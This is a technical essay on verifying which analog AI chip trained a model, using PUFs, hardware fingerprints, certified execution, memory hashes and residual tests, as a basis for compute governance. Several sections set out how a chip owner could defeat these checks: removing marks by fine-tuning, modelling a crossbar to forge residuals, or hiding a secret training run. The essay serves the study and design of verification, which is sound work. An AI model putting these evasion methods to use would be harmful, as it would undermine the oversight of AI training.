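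| Model | Works only on this chip | Last adjusted to it | Trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photonic equaliser | Not tested | Yes | Partly; a computer fitted the weights |
| Flash-memory network | Yes, in simulation | Yes, to its measured pattern | No |
| Peking University chip | Largely, for copied settings | Yes | Only the final tuning |
| LeNet on memristors | No | Yes | Yes, with a digital processor |
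| PUF-encrypted weights | Yes, in simulation | No | No |
| PUF marks in distillation | No | No | No |

### Hard cases for the final weights

**A model trained elsewhere and briefly tuned on the chip.** Bashir and colleagues' analysis helps to explain why this case is so difficult. Near a good solution, the model's remaining error r is approximately

r = J Δθ + B Δξ,

where Δξ stands for the chip's manufacturing errors and Δθ for the adjustment to the weights. The matrices J and B describe how strongly each affects the output. The smallest adjustment that minimises the error is

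Δθ = −J⁺ B Δξ,

where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J, the standard tool for least-squares problems. This adjustment depends on the chip's errors but not on where the earlier training took place or how long it lasted. Some traces of the earlier training can remain in combinations of weights that do not affect the output, but they would not reveal which hardware did the work.

The tuning can also be short. Suppose each step removes 5% of the remaining mismatch between the model and the chip. After 90 steps, only about 1% (0.95⁹⁰) of the mismatch is left. If the original training took 100,000 steps on digital hardware, the analog chip would have run less than 0.1% of the steps but left nearly its full mark on the weights.

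If a model is trained on the analog chip and then fine-tuned digitally, the same arithmetic works against the verifier, because fine-tuning tends to remove the chip's mark. The weights contain corrections for errors that a digital chip doesn't have, so on a digital chip the corrections themselves cause errors. If each fine-tuning step removes 5% of what is left of the removable mark, about 99% of it is gone after 90 steps, even if the analog chip did all 100,000 steps before that. The absence of a mark is therefore poor evidence that the chip did not train the model.

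Marks did survive 50 rounds in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, where an attacker added a new decoder and trained it together with the marked encoder. The decoder could adapt to a constant shift in the encoder's outputs, so removing the shift would have done little to improve the model. Training is more likely to remove a correction for a faulty transistor if the correction makes the digital model less accurate. Parts of the correction that do not affect accuracy could last longer, but nobody seems to have measured how large they are.

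When a training run is spread over a thousand chips, how strongly each chip marks the model depends on how the developer divides the work. One common method gives every chip a full copy of the model and a different share of the data, then averages the updates. The final weights fit the average of the chips' errors, so each chip leaves only a thousandth of the mark it would leave if it trained the model alone.

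A chip's mark is much harder to detect when a model is trained on many chips, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the verifier knows the pattern that a chip would leave, and that the pattern is 1% as large as the ordinary spread of the weights. If the model was trained on one chip, the verifier needs (5 / 0.01)² = 250,000 independent weights to get a match at least five standard deviations above chance. With a thousand chips, the mark is a thousand times weaker, so the verifier needs a million times as many weights, or 250 billion, and each chip would have to hold all of them.

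Averaging also makes the model more portable. Bashir and colleagues trained shared settings on many simulated chips, using 16 new ones at each step. These settings worked better on unseen chips than settings fitted to a single chip. In the banknote task, the shared settings kept 93.7% accuracy at the highest level of variation, compared with 67.9% for the single-chip settings. Errors common to all the chips do not average out, so the final weights may still show which design or production batch the developer used.

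Developers of large models also split the model itself across chips, so each chip holds different weights and can leave its full mark on them. In the example, spreading a model with 250 million weights over a thousand chips would put 250,000 on each, just enough for the test. If the developer instead ran ten copies of a model, each split over a hundred chips, every mark would be ten times weaker, and each chip would need to hold 25 million weights for the test to work.

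To use these partial marks, the verifier must know which chip held which weights. If a chip fails near the end of the run and a replacement takes over its weights, further training will gradually replace the old chip's mark with the new one's. The final weights do not contain this history, so the verifier would have to look for it in the step-by-step record of the run.

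## What it takes to tie a training record to a chip

A step-by-step record could show which chips worked on a model and when. But a record is only a file, and the prover can write any chip's name in it. To trust the name, the verifier needs something in the record that only that chip could have supplied. There are three ways to bind the two together, and each proves something different:

- **A signature.** The chip derives a key from its PUF and signs the finished record. This proves that a chip with that key signed the file, not that it did the work.
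- **A running hash of memory.** A hash is a short digest that changes completely if any bit of the input changes. The chip mixes PUF responses into a hash of its memory, block by block. This proves that the chip was present and held that content.
- **The computed numbers.** The chip's manufacturing deviations shift the results of its multiplications, and the record contains those results. This proves that the multiplications passed through that hardware.

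### Signatures and certified execution

Suppose a developer trains a model on a digital cluster and then copies the training record to a small analog chip. The chip derives its key with a fuzzy extractor and signs it. The signature is valid, although the chip did none of the training. An ordinary stored key has the same weakness.

Certified execution closes part of this gap. *Controlled Physical Unknown Functions* (Gassend, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) proposed it for projects such as SETI@home, which spread a large computation over volunteers' computers. A volunteer could make up a result without doing the work. With certified execution, the customer relies on the manufacturer, who can confirm having made the chip, instead of on the chip's owner.

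In a naive version, the customer sends a program and a challenge. The chip runs the program and uses its PUF's response to the challenge as the key for a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with the key can compute. But an ordinary PUF gives its response to anyone who supplies the challenge, so the chip's owner can read the challenge on its way in, get the response from the PUF, and put a valid tag on a false result.

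A controlled PUF is physically inseparable from an algorithm that restricts access to it. Programs on the chip never see the response to a challenge of their choice. Instead they can call a function that combines the response with a hash of the program itself:

GetSecret(c) = Hash(Hash(program), PUF(c)).

The customer already knows PUF(c) from an earlier trusted exchange and can calculate the secret for their own program. If the owner runs a different program with the same challenge, the chip produces a different secret, and nobody can work back from it to the response. Certified execution then takes four steps:

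1. The customer sends the program and a challenge c.
2. The chip runs the program and obtains a result.
3. The chip calls GetSecret(c) and returns the result with a MAC made from the secret.
4. The customer calculates the same secret and checks the MAC.

Changing even one instruction in the program makes the check fail. In *Controlled Physical Random Functions and Applications*, Gassend, van Dijk and colleagues later added a version that convinces third parties. A second program on the same chip regenerates the key and reports whether the MAC on the old result is genuine. Nobody has to repeat the original computation, which would suit analog training because nobody can repeat an analog run exactly.

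All of this assumes that programs run privately and correctly on the chip. Gassend and colleagues justify the assumption partly by wrapping the PUF around the control logic. For example, the delay wires of a silicon PUF can form a cage over the chip, so cutting through them changes the responses. They add that correct computation is easier to ensure when the processor and memory are on the same device.

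An analog accelerator would probably not meet that condition. The program would run on a digital controller, which sends inputs to the analog array and reads the outputs. If the array lies outside the protected part, the owner could disconnect it and feed the controller numbers from another machine. The program would still run as written, and the certificate would still be valid. The 2002 report also suggests that a secure chip could closely supervise a faster, insecure one, but the secure chip would still need a way to check where the answers came from.

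The European NEUROPULS project plans to make such a swap harder. In its design, the PUF response depends on the photonic chip, the electronic control chip and the connections between them, including the amplifiers and converters, so replacing either chip would change the response.

### The NEUROPULS memory hash

Pavanello and colleagues describe how the NEUROPULS accelerator would prove the contents of its memory to an outside party (attestation) in order to detect altered software.

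1. The verifier sends a timestamp t and a challenge c_1.
2. The device computes the response r_1 = PUF(c_1). Together, r_1 and t seed a random number generator, which determines the order in which the device visits its memory blocks m_1, m_2, … m_n.
3. The device hashes the first block with the first response: h_1 = Hash(m_1, r_1).
4. Each response becomes the next challenge, r_(i+1) = PUF(r_i), and the device extends the hash: h_(i+1) = Hash(m_(i+1), r_(i+1), h_i).
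5. The device returns only the last hash, h_n. The verifier computes the same value from a copy of the expected memory and a model of the PUF. It accepts if the two values agree and the answer arrived in time.

The time limit stops a compromised device from moving altered memory out of the way while the hash runs. The photonic PUF should deliver at least 5 gigabits per second, so it would not slow the hashing, and the verifier could set a tight limit.

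The protocol needs a strong PUF that is "ideally reliable", because one wrong bit changes every later response and the final hash. At the 0.79% bit error rate that Park and Kim measured on memristors, a 128-bit response has no errors only 36% of the time, and ten in a row have none about once in 26,000 attempts. The bit error rate would have to be below about 8 in 100 million for a chain of a thousand blocks to succeed 99% of the time. The photonic PUFs compared earlier had error rates between 2.6% and about 12%. The verifier could calculate helper data for every response and send it with the challenge, but the request would grow with the size of the memory, and the helper data would reveal part of each response.

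A second difficulty is that the verifier needs a model to predict the PUF's responses, while a strong PUF is useful because attackers cannot predict them. Anyone who stole the model could answer without the chip. Instead of keeping a model, the verifier could record some chains of responses at enrolment and use each chain once. This works because a chain depends only on c_1 and not on the memory. A chain of a thousand 128-bit responses takes only 16 kilobytes.

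That independence also helps a dishonest owner. If the owner can query the PUF freely, they can collect responses from the genuine chip and compute the hash on another computer that holds the expected content. The time limit makes this harder, and a controlled PUF that never releases its raw responses would prevent it. Without such a PUF, the hash proves only that someone had access to both the chip and the content.

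For a training record, the memory would contain the latest snapshot of the weights. The verifier would not know the snapshot in advance, but could store the hash with its arrival time and ask for the snapshot later. If the snapshot matched the hash, that would show that the chip held those weights at that moment. It would not show where the weights came from, since the owner could have copied them onto the chip just beforehand.

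Hashing also requires exact bits, but read noise prevents analog conductances from being read exactly. The hash would therefore have to cover a digital copy of the weights rather than the analog components that do the computing.

### A test on the recorded outputs

Direct evidence that a chip did the computing has to come from the results. Let W be the matrix of intended weights, D the chip's deviations from them, x the input and e the noise. The recorded output is

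y = (W + D) x + e.

The verifier takes W and x from the record, multiplies them on a digital computer and subtracts the product from the recorded output. The residual is

r = y − W x = D x + e.

If the verifier measured D at enrolment, it can predict the residual as p = D x and check whether r and p are correlated.

In the earlier 2 by 2 crossbar example, the design outputs were 13.0 and 8.0 microamperes. Chip A's second reading was 13.27 and 7.92, which leaves residuals of +0.27 and −0.08. These fit chip A, whose deviations predict +0.3 and −0.1, much better than chip B, whose deviations predict −0.3 and +0.1.

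With more noise, the verifier needs more outputs. Suppose a crossbar has 256 columns, the deviations typically contribute 1% of an output, and the noise is 3%. No single output identifies the chip, but the verifier can combine them in a score:

z = Σ_k r_k p_k / (σ √(Σ_k p_k²)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For the wrong chip, z scatters around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1. For the right chip, its average is √256 × (1/3) = 5.3. A single multiplication therefore separates the two by about 5.3 standard deviations. With a threshold halfway between, the test rejects the right chip about 0.4% of the time and accepts a wrong one about 0.6% of the time. Four multiplications with different inputs double the separation, and both error rates fall below one in a million.

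A training run involves so many multiplications that even very small deviations could be enough to tie its record to a chip. If the deviations contributed only 0.01% of each output, the verifier would need 10,000 multiplications to reach the same 5.3.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The record contains raw outputs.** Final labels hide most deviations. In *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, 89% of the wrong bits came from neurons with a predicted voltage difference below 30 millivolts, so a one-bit output reveals a deviation only in close calls. Coarse converters also hurt. If typical outputs fill a fifth of the converter's range, 8 bits add a rounding error of only 0.6%, but 4 bits add 9%, and the verifier needs about ten times as many outputs.
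- **The verifier knows the intended weights and the input.** Any mistake in W leaves an error in the residual that acts as more noise.
- **Enrolment was precise.** Suppose the verifier measured D with 256 test inputs. If it averaged nine readings of each, the separation falls from 5.3 to 3.8. With 900 readings, almost nothing is lost.
- **Different chips have independent deviations.** The two photonic processors that Arnal Martínez and colleagues measured had a common phase profile. The verifier would have to subtract whatever all chips of a design share.
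- **The deviations have not changed since enrolment**, and nobody has added a forged residual to numbers from another machine.

On a photonic mesh, D also depends on the weights, so the verifier would need a model that computes the mesh's matrix from its built-in phases and heater settings.

Enrolment of this kind is feasible on a small scale. *Precise neural network computation with imprecise analog devices* (2016) measured how each neuron on an analog chip responded to chosen inputs. The aim was to train a network that suited the chip, but a verifier could use the same measurements to predict residuals.

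### Why in-situ training defeats the simple test

The residual test requires a recorded W. One is available when a computer calculates the weights before a controller writes them into the array, which *Hardware implementation of memristor-based artificial neural networks* calls ex situ training. With in situ training, the weights may exist only as conductances. The array multiplies by the sum G = W + D, and the training rule adjusts this sum until the outputs are right.

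The verifier then has no way to split the sum. For any weights W_A on chip A, there are weights on chip B that give identical outputs for every input:

W_B = W_A + D_A − D_B.

More data does not help, because both explanations fit all of it equally well. If training in the toy crossbar settles at total conductances of 50, 20, 30 and 40 microsiemens, the outputs are 13.0 and 8.0 whichever chip did the training, and the +0.3 that identified chip A is gone.

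The problem is less serious if the hardware keeps a separate record of its settings. If a photonic mesh's record includes the heater voltages at each step, the verifier can add the enrolled built-in phases and predict the outputs, even if training took place in situ. A digital copy of the intended weights, kept by a crossbar's controller, helps in a similar way. The problem remains difficult for a crossbar that updates its cells with pulses and keeps no such copy.

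Even there, training cannot cancel every hardware error. It can cancel a converter's gain error by rescaling a column of weights, and a constant offset by adjusting a bias weight, but it cannot cancel uneven spacing between the converter's levels. An 8-bit converter has 255 boundaries between levels, and each can be slightly off. To measure these errors, the verifier would first have to estimate the 256 unknown conductances in a column from the logged inputs and outputs, which takes more than 256 different inputs between one weight update and the next.

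Stuck cells also remain. Training adjusts the other weights to compensate for them, but a log of the conductances would show a few cells whose conductance never changes, whatever pulses they receive.

The richest source may be the way each cell responds to update pulses. Wu, Rasch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Gradient-based Training on Analog In-memory Computing*, model an intended change Δw to a weight w as

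w_new = w + Δw q_+(w) for an increase, and w + Δw q_−(w) for a decrease.

An ideal cell would have q_+ = q_− = 1. In a real cell, q_+ and q_− are equal only at one value of the weight w, the symmetric point w_s. A simple model is q_+ = 1 − (w − w_s)/τ and q_− = 1 + (w − w_s)/τ, where τ describes how symmetric the cell is. Above w_s, increases are smaller than intended and decreases are larger, so a random mixture of the two pulls the weight back towards w_s.

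This pull never stops. Even at the best weight w*, some training examples push the weight up and others push it down. If the loss near w* is ½(w − w*)² and the average size of a push is g, the weight settles at

w = (w* + (g/τ) w_s) / (1 + g/τ).

If w* = 0.5 and g/τ = 0.1, a cell with a symmetric point of −0.2 settles at 0.436, and one with a symmetric point of +0.1 settles at 0.464. Unlike a fixed deviation, this difference shows up in the total conductance. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, the resulting error did not shrink when they lowered the learning rate, so training more slowly would not remove it.

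The verifier does not know the best weights, w*, but can treat them as noise and look for the pattern of symmetric points across many weights. If the best weights have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the symmetric points one of 0.2, the pattern is 4% as large as the spread of the weights. A match five standard deviations above chance would then take about 16,000 weights. Like other marks in finished models, a match would be evidence of where someone last adjusted the weights, so the verifier would have to repeat the test on snapshots from the whole run.

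Designers are trying to eliminate the pull because it makes models less accurate. One calibration method sends each cell alternating up and down pulses until it settles at its symmetric point. In *Dynamic Symmetric Point Tracking*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in simulation that it took more than 2,000 pulses to estimate the average symmetric point to within 1%. They propose estimating the points and correcting for them during training. This would weaken the mark in the weights, but the running estimates would be a fingerprint of the array, and a verifier could ask for them as part of the record.

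A log of individual pulses could contain further evidence. *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses* (Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues, 2026) simulated training on photographs of house numbers by replaying measurements of how 1,189 phase-change devices and 1,268 filamentary memristors responded to repeated identical pulses. Each pulse changed a device's conductance by a partly random amount that also depended on its conductance at the time. With phase-change devices, standard backpropagation took 378 pulses per device, while the paper's own method took 6.4 and reached about the same accuracy, 82.5%.

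Fewer pulses would give the verifier less evidence. Suppose the average step differs between cells by 10%, and individual steps scatter by 100%. For an array of 1,024 cells, the right chip then scores about 0.1 × √(1,024 × pulses per cell), which is 8 with 6.4 pulses per cell and 62 with 378. Both figures assume accurate readings of the conductances before and after the pulses. The training method of Dupuis and colleagues saves effort by not reading the devices after each pulse, so the verifier would have to request extra readings. Their simulations measured accuracy and did not try to identify the devices.

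### What happened with camera fingerprints

Police and courts already use a version of the residual test on photographs. The pixels of a camera sensor differ slightly in their sensitivity to light, an effect called photo-response non-uniformity. Butora and Bas (2024), in *The Adobe Hidden Feature and its Impact on Sensor Attribution*, give the standard model:

I = I_0 + K I_0 + Θ,

where I is the photograph, I_0 is the same image without noise, K contains the relative error of each pixel, and Θ is random noise. The term K I_0 has the same role as D x. An investigator removes the noise from a photograph with a filter, subtracts the result from the original and keeps the residual. Residuals from many photographs by one camera give an estimate of K. The investigator then checks whether the residual of a disputed photograph correlates with it.

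The evidence for identifying cameras by their sensor fingerprints once looked very strong. *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (2009) covered more than a million images from 6,896 cameras of 150 models. According to *Forensic Camera Identification* (2024), that study standardized the method for use in court. *Rethinking Image Sensor Noise for Forensic Advantage* (2018) cites a false acceptance rate of 0.0024% and a false rejection rate of 2.4%.

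The method is unreliable for some newer cameras. According to Butora and Bas, Iuliani and colleagues tested about 33,000 pictures from recent phones and cameras and found false match rates above 5% for several models, including the iPhone 11 Pro and the Leica Q2. For the Fujifilm X-T30, *Forensic Camera Identification* cites a true negative rate of 0.8%, which means the test wrongly matched nearly every picture from other cameras of that model.

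Butora and Bas found what caused the false matches for the Leica Q2. Five of the seven sources they examined gave false matches, and all five had processed their pictures with Adobe software. The software adds a faint repeating pattern to prevent visible bands when it reduces an image from 16 to 8 bits per colour, so different cameras had the same pattern in their residuals. The false matches disappeared once they removed the pattern.

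Analog chips could acquire shared patterns in the same way, from common control software, calibration routines or rounding. Error rates measured on one generation of chips might not hold for the next. A test could also pick up patterns from the model being trained instead of the chip. *PRNU-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for camera identification, penalizes methods that recognize a picture's content instead of the sensor. A fair test on chips would likewise have to train the same model on several chips and several models on each chip.

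A verifier of training records can calculate W x, whereas a camera investigator has to estimate the scene with a filter. The verifier's task is harder in another way, because training rewrites the chip's weights, while a camera's pixels stay fixed as it takes pictures. Forgery is a danger in both settings. Goljan, Fridrich and Chen's *Sensor Noise Camera Identification* addresses attackers who estimate one camera's fingerprint and add it to an image from another camera.

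Nobody seems to have tested whether the recorded outputs of an analog training run can identify the chip. Researchers have trained memristor networks in situ since at least 2018, when Li, Belkin and colleagues published *Efficient and self-adaptive in-situ learning in multilayer memristor neural networks*, but they usually measure accuracy, while fingerprinting researchers usually measure PUF responses. A direct test would be to enrol several nominally identical chips, train the same model on each, and have someone match the unlabelled records to the chips.

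### The premises behind "this record came from chip C"

Even a perfect residual test would support only part of this claim. The full argument needs six premises:

- **Enrolment.** Someone the verifier trusts measured the genuine chip C. If the owner supplied the measurements, a match identifies whichever chip the owner chose to measure.
- **Identity.** The test accepts chip C and almost never accepts another chip, including others of the same design and batch.
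- **Computation.** The recorded multiplications passed through the chip that the test identified. A signature or a memory hash cannot establish this. A residual test can, if nobody forged the residuals, and so can certified execution, if its protection extends to the analog array.
- **Continuity.** The recorded steps follow from one another and lead to the final model.
- **Freshness.** The computation took place when the record says it did.
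- **Completeness.** The record covers all the training that the chip did in that period.

Proof-of-learning, the method behind Shavit's re-run test, addresses continuity. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Proof-of-Learning* to show that someone had done the work of training, so they designed it to tolerate differences between chips. An honest record should pass whichever chip did the computing, so the verifier needs a separate test to identify the chip.

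The verifier can choose random steps after the run and apply the residual test to them. If the prover did 10% of the steps on other hardware and the test catches every such step it examines, testing 50 random steps would catch at least one about 99.5% of the time.

Because a chip's deviations are fixed, a run from last year has the same residuals as one from last week, and a prover could present the old run as new. Gassend and colleagues left a single-use random number out of their basic protocol for certified execution because a pure computation gives the same result on any day. But the date of a training run can matter, since rules may apply from a certain date or limit the computing done in a month. The verifier could issue a random number just before the run and require the prover to derive the starting weights and data order from it. The recorded run then could not have started before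 the number was issued. If the prover also sends a hash of each snapshot as soon as it exists, the chip must have computed that snapshot by the time the hash arrives.

Showing that the records are complete is harder, because a chip with a genuine record of one run could also have been used for a second, secret run. All three bindings apply only to the records that the prover hands over. In Shavit's proposal, firmware on every chip occasionally saves a copy of the weights in memory, and the prover must produce a matching training record for each copy. Inspectors check a random sample of chips, and governments track chip sales so that nobody can build up a hidden stock. If a secret run used 1% of a developer's chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

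Because reads on analog chips are noisy, inspectors would also have to accept an approximate match between a saved copy and the declared record. A prover might then pass off a secretly fine-tuned version of a declared model as the model itself.

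## Whether the owner of a chip can imitate it

The residual test identifies a chip by its deviations, so anyone who knows those deviations can fake the result. In the earlier 2 by 2 crossbar example, a digital computer can calculate the design values for the two columns, 13.0 and 8.0 microamperes. Someone who knows that chip A typically deviates by +0.3 and −0.1 can add these amounts and a little random noise, then record 13.28 and 7.91, which match chip A even if it never ran.

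### Copying the object and copying its responses

In *SIMPL Systems*, Rührmair (2009) distinguishes three kinds of copy. An exact physical clone is a second object that reproduces the first. A functional physical clone gives the same responses as the original but may have a completely different structure or size. A digital clone is a computer program that calculates those responses.

The word "unclonable" usually refers to physical copying. Pavanello and colleagues point out that physical unclonability depends on how precise today's factories are, so engineers have to reassess it for every design. According to *Unclonability and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2022), classical cryptography often assumes that hardware has this property. The assumption has failed at least once, when researchers used a focused ion beam to edit a chip's circuits and clone a PUF based on the start-up pattern of ordinary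 memory (cited in Albright, Gelfand and Dixon, *Polynomial Bounds for Learning Noisy Optical Physical Unclonable Functions*, 2023).

An exact clone of a memristor array looks much harder to make than a functional one, because even a difference of two oxygen vacancies in a filament shifts the resistance. For a functional clone, another crossbar of the same design gives nearly the same outputs once its weights are adjusted to offset the difference between the two chips' deviations. But a forger doesn't need either clone, because a training record is a file of numbers, which a digital clone can produce.

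### The owner in place of the stranger

In most PUF research, the attacker is an outsider, such as a counterfeiter, an eavesdropper or a thief who has copied a model, and the device's owner and the verifier are on the same side. Rührmair's formal definition limits the total time an attacker may spend with the device and requires the attacker to return it before the test begins.

When a verifier checks a training record, the suspected forger is the chip's owner. The owner can keep the chip for years, run any input thousands of times at a steady temperature, and cut open a spare chip of the same design. Owners do some of this anyway as routine maintenance. For example, the operator of a photonic mesh already has a calibration table containing the built-in phases that a forger would need.

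Security researchers call an attacker with full knowledge of a system a white-box adversary. Sorrentino and colleagues observe that device-level studies often report variability, noise or robustness without defining what the attacker knows, can access or wants. A PUF that resists every attack tested in a paper may therefore still be easy for its owner to model.

### Why n measurements describe a linear crossbar

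Let G = W + D be the conductances that a crossbar really has, with the intended weights W and the deviations D. If the crossbar is perfectly linear and has no noise, an input x gives the output y = G x. The owner applies n different inputs, where n is the number of rows, and collects them as the columns of a matrix X. The outputs form a matrix Y = G X, so

G = Y X⁻¹ and D = G − W.

The inverse exists as long as no input is a combination of the others. The easiest way to meet this condition is to switch on one row at a time. On chip A, 0.2 volts on the first row alone gives 10.4 and 3.8 microamperes, and 0.1 volts on the second row alone gives 2.9 and 4.1. Adding these gives 13.3 and 7.9, chip A's typical output when both rows are on at these voltages. The owner can predict every other output by scaling and adding the same two measurements.

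The number of challenges a linear chip accepts is a poor guide to how hard the chip is to model. A crossbar with 256 rows and 256 columns accepts 2²⁵⁶ different on-off challenges, but it has only 65,536 conductances, and 256 measurements are enough to find them because each returns 256 numbers.

The owner has to repeat the measurements because of read noise. In the earlier example with 3% noise, 900 readings of each of 256 inputs gave the verifier a nearly perfect enrolment. The owner can take the same 230,400 readings in about a quarter of a second, at one reading per microsecond. A rougher estimate may be enough, because its errors can stand in for part of the noise that a real chip would add. A verifier could notice over many multiplications that these errors repeat, but the owner can make them smaller by taking more readings.

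Albright and colleagues proved a general version of this for optical PUFs in which the challenge is a pattern of clear and dark pixels. Ordinary linear regression can learn such a PUF to any desired accuracy, and the number of noisy measurements it needs grows only polynomially with the PUF's size. They compare the task with Learning With Errors, a noisy linear problem hard enough that cryptographers base encryption on it. The main difference is that in Learning With Errors, the solver sees only the remainder of each result after division by a fixed number. If a crossbar output only the remainder, such as 0.3 for a current of 13.3, the owner would learn much less about its conductances, but the chip would also be useless for multiplying.

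Coarse digitisation is a bigger obstacle to imitation than noise. A comparator that reports only which of two columns carries more current gives the owner an inequality instead of an equation. Still, two columns with 256 rows have only 256 unknown differences. An arbiter PUF has the same mathematical form because its delays add up along the path. Rührmair, Hilgers and colleagues pointed out in *Optical PUFs Reloaded* (2013) that 129 numbers are enough to describe one with 128-bit challenges. An AI accelerator normally needs finer converters than a comparator, and these reveal more to the owner.

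Non-linearity adds unknowns to a model of the chip. Because a light detector squares the field, modeling a detector with 256 inputs can require 65,536 numbers. Regression can still find these numbers, because the output is a weighted sum of known products of the inputs. Albright and colleagues extended their proof to weakly non-linear materials but left the strongly non-linear case open for PUFs with pixel patterns. Strong non-linearity might therefore protect a fingerprint, but engineers who want accurate multiplication try to avoid it.

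### What modelling studies have found

Electronic strong PUFs were vulnerable to machine learning. In *PUF Modeling Attacks*, Rührmair and Sölter called modelling them with machine learning the most relevant and effective attack on strong PUFs at the time. Pavanello and colleagues report that models predicted XOR arbiter PUFs, which combine the bits of several arbiters, with more than 99% accuracy. Noise even helped the attackers, because a bit that flips when the same input is repeated reveals that two signals arrive at almost the same moment.

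One type, the SHIC PUF, reportedly has proven protection because it stores so much independent information that known responses reveal nothing about the others. It takes up about a square centimetre. Reading it is slow, which would make it a poor accelerator, and a patient owner could still read all of it.

Attempts to imitate optical PUFs had mixed results. Rührmair and colleagues collected 100,000 speckle images from each of three tokens like Pappu's but failed to predict new ones. In one test, they got about half the bits wrong, no better than guessing. This is partly because each position of the laser lights up mainly its own part of the token, so one image says little about another. They then built a compact version, in which a fixed laser shines through a grid of switchable pixels. The light fields from the pixels add up, and the researchers could predict new images as long as they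 had raw ones to learn from. In *Linear and non-linear machine learning attacks on physical unclonable functions*, Lachner (2023) predicted a simulated PUF of this kind almost perfectly, and every model also met the thesis's success criterion on data from a real one. The compact version is the better guide to an AI accelerator, which also combines a fixed set of inputs.

In *A Photonic Physically Unclonable Function's Resilience to Multiple-Valued Machine Learning Attacks*, Henderson, Henderson and colleagues (2024) simulated a photonic PUF with 24 cells, each contributing one bit to the response. They trained 6,600 neural-network models, using 33 ways of encoding the challenges and responses. The models needed at least 1,000 challenge-response pairs to do better than chance. With 100,000 pairs, most encodings still averaged below 60% accuracy, but the best result was 94%, and an attacker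 can choose the best encoding.

The researchers call the PUF resilient because an attacker would struggle to collect so many challenge-response pairs, but the chip's owner would not. At the 25 gigabits per second planned for the NEUROPULS project's PUF, sending 100,000 24-bit challenges would take about a tenth of a millisecond.

A companion paper, *Designing a Photonic Physically Unclonable Function Having Resilience to Machine Learning Attacks* (2024), attributes the resilience to the responses' resemblance to white noise. But responses that look random can still be determined by a few numbers. In the simulation, a 2 by 2 matrix describes how each optical component changes the light's polarisation. Products and sums of 2 by 2 matrices are also 2 by 2 matrices, so a single one describes a whole cell, however many components it has. An owner who could measure the light leaving a cell, instead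 of only the one bit that the design keeps, could find this matrix with a few inputs.

Mahdian and colleagues calculated responses from the measured spectra of real couplers. They trained three simple models on 10,000 noise-free challenge-response pairs, and the models got more than 40% of the bits wrong on ten new challenges. However, an owner with a coupler's measured spectrum could calculate its responses the same way, without machine learning.

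Park and Kim tested their memristor design against a neural network trained on 1,000 samples. The network reproduced about 98% of the training data but scored close to 50% on 100 new samples. Those 100 samples contain 204,800 output bits, which is easily enough to show that the network was guessing, but the test doesn't rule out a better attack succeeding.

The tested system consists of sixteen blocks like the array described earlier, each with only 256 possible inputs. If the blocks work independently, 1,000 random samples cover about 98% of each block's inputs. An attacker could record the outputs for those inputs, look them up when the inputs recur, and guess the rest. Apart from read noise, this would predict about 99% of the bits in new samples. Park and Kim's decryption method relies on such a table. They can also mix a fresh random number into each session, which would hide the array's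 inputs from an eavesdropper but probably not from the owner.

A PUF that resists one attack may still be predictable, because another method or more data might have worked. A fair test for AI verification would let the attacker see the circuit design, choose millions of inputs and read the raw outputs. Sorrentino and colleagues find that researchers are inconsistent in how they evaluate resistance to modelling, and that relatively few studies measure fabricated chips under realistic conditions.

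### The verifier needs the same model as the forger

The residual test requires a model of the chip, and anyone with such a model can also produce residuals that pass.

In some authentication schemes, such as *TREVERSE* (2018), the verifier holds a simulation of the PUF inside the other party's device. This works as long as outsiders have neither the device nor the simulation. If the suspect is the device's owner, protecting the verifier's simulation is not enough, because the owner can measure the chip and build their own simulation.

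A chip that nobody can model does not solve the problem either, because the challenges and responses that the verifier could store at enrolment would cover only a tiny share of the inputs a training run might use.

The model also creates a risk for an honest owner. If the verifier is a rival state and holds the model, it could fabricate the record of a forbidden run and attribute it to the owner's chip.

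To escape the dilemma, the verifier needs some advantage over the owner.

### Hiding the raw outputs

The verifier might have an advantage over the owner if a trusted party could measure D through a test port before delivery and then permanently disable the port. The chip would then encrypt its raw outputs for the verifier and give the owner only processed results. Experiments by Rührmair and colleagues lend this approach some support, because their attack on the compact optical PUF required raw images.

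The owner needs accurate results to train a model. If those results still contain the deviations, the owner can recover the deviations by averaging, even after rounding. The chip could subtract D x before releasing each result, but calculating D x digitally takes as many multiplications as the analog array performs, so the chip would lose its main benefit. Corrections that need less computation, such as one offset per column, leave most of the pattern in place. A well-equipped owner might also open the chip and measure the signals before the controller encrypts them.

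### Surprise challenges

The verifier could instead send challenges at unannounced times and demand immediate answers. This works best if the owner has had no chance to model the chip, for instance because the verifier delivers it just before the run and the raw outputs stay hidden. If the owner can see the raw outputs of a linear crossbar, a quarter of a second may be enough to model it.

Even an owner who cannot model the chip can keep the genuine one connected to answer challenges while other hardware does the training. To prevent this, the verifier would have to hide the challenges among the training inputs, so that the owner had to send every input through the genuine chip. That is hard when the owner prepares the training data and knows which inputs to expect.

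### Racing a simulation

Another approach is to publish the model and rely on the chip being faster than any simulation of it. *Hardware-Based Public-Key Cryptography with Public Physically Unclonable Functions* (2009) defines a public PUF as one that people can simulate, but only very slowly, even with ample computing power. Rührmair's SIMPL systems ("simulation possible, but laborious") follow the same principle with a smaller gap in speed between the device and its simulation. His later *SIMPL Systems as a Keyless Cryptographic and Security Primitive* emphasises that the device holds no secret information that an attacker could steal.

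To identify a SIMPL system, the verifier sends random challenges and accepts only answers that arrive within twice the device's longest response time. The verifier then checks all the answers, or a random sample of them, with a slow simulation. Network delays could hide a small difference in speed between the device and a simulation, so Rührmair suggests feedback loops, in which earlier responses determine later challenges. If the device takes 1 microsecond per response and a simulation takes 2, a chain of a million responses takes 1 second on the device and 2 seconds in simulation.

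This could suit AI training very well because training is already a chain, in which each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. If provers had to send a hash of every snapshot as soon as it existed, one who simulated the chip, even perfectly, would fall further and further behind. The verifier could check random segments later, as in Shavit's re-run test.

But an ordinary crossbar is a poor candidate, because Rührmair's definition rules out any system that an attacker can simulate by doing the slow part in advance and then answering new challenges quickly. For a linear crossbar, the slow part is measuring G. After that, each response takes one matrix multiplication, which digital AI chips do fast, and multiplying by W + D takes no longer than multiplying by W.

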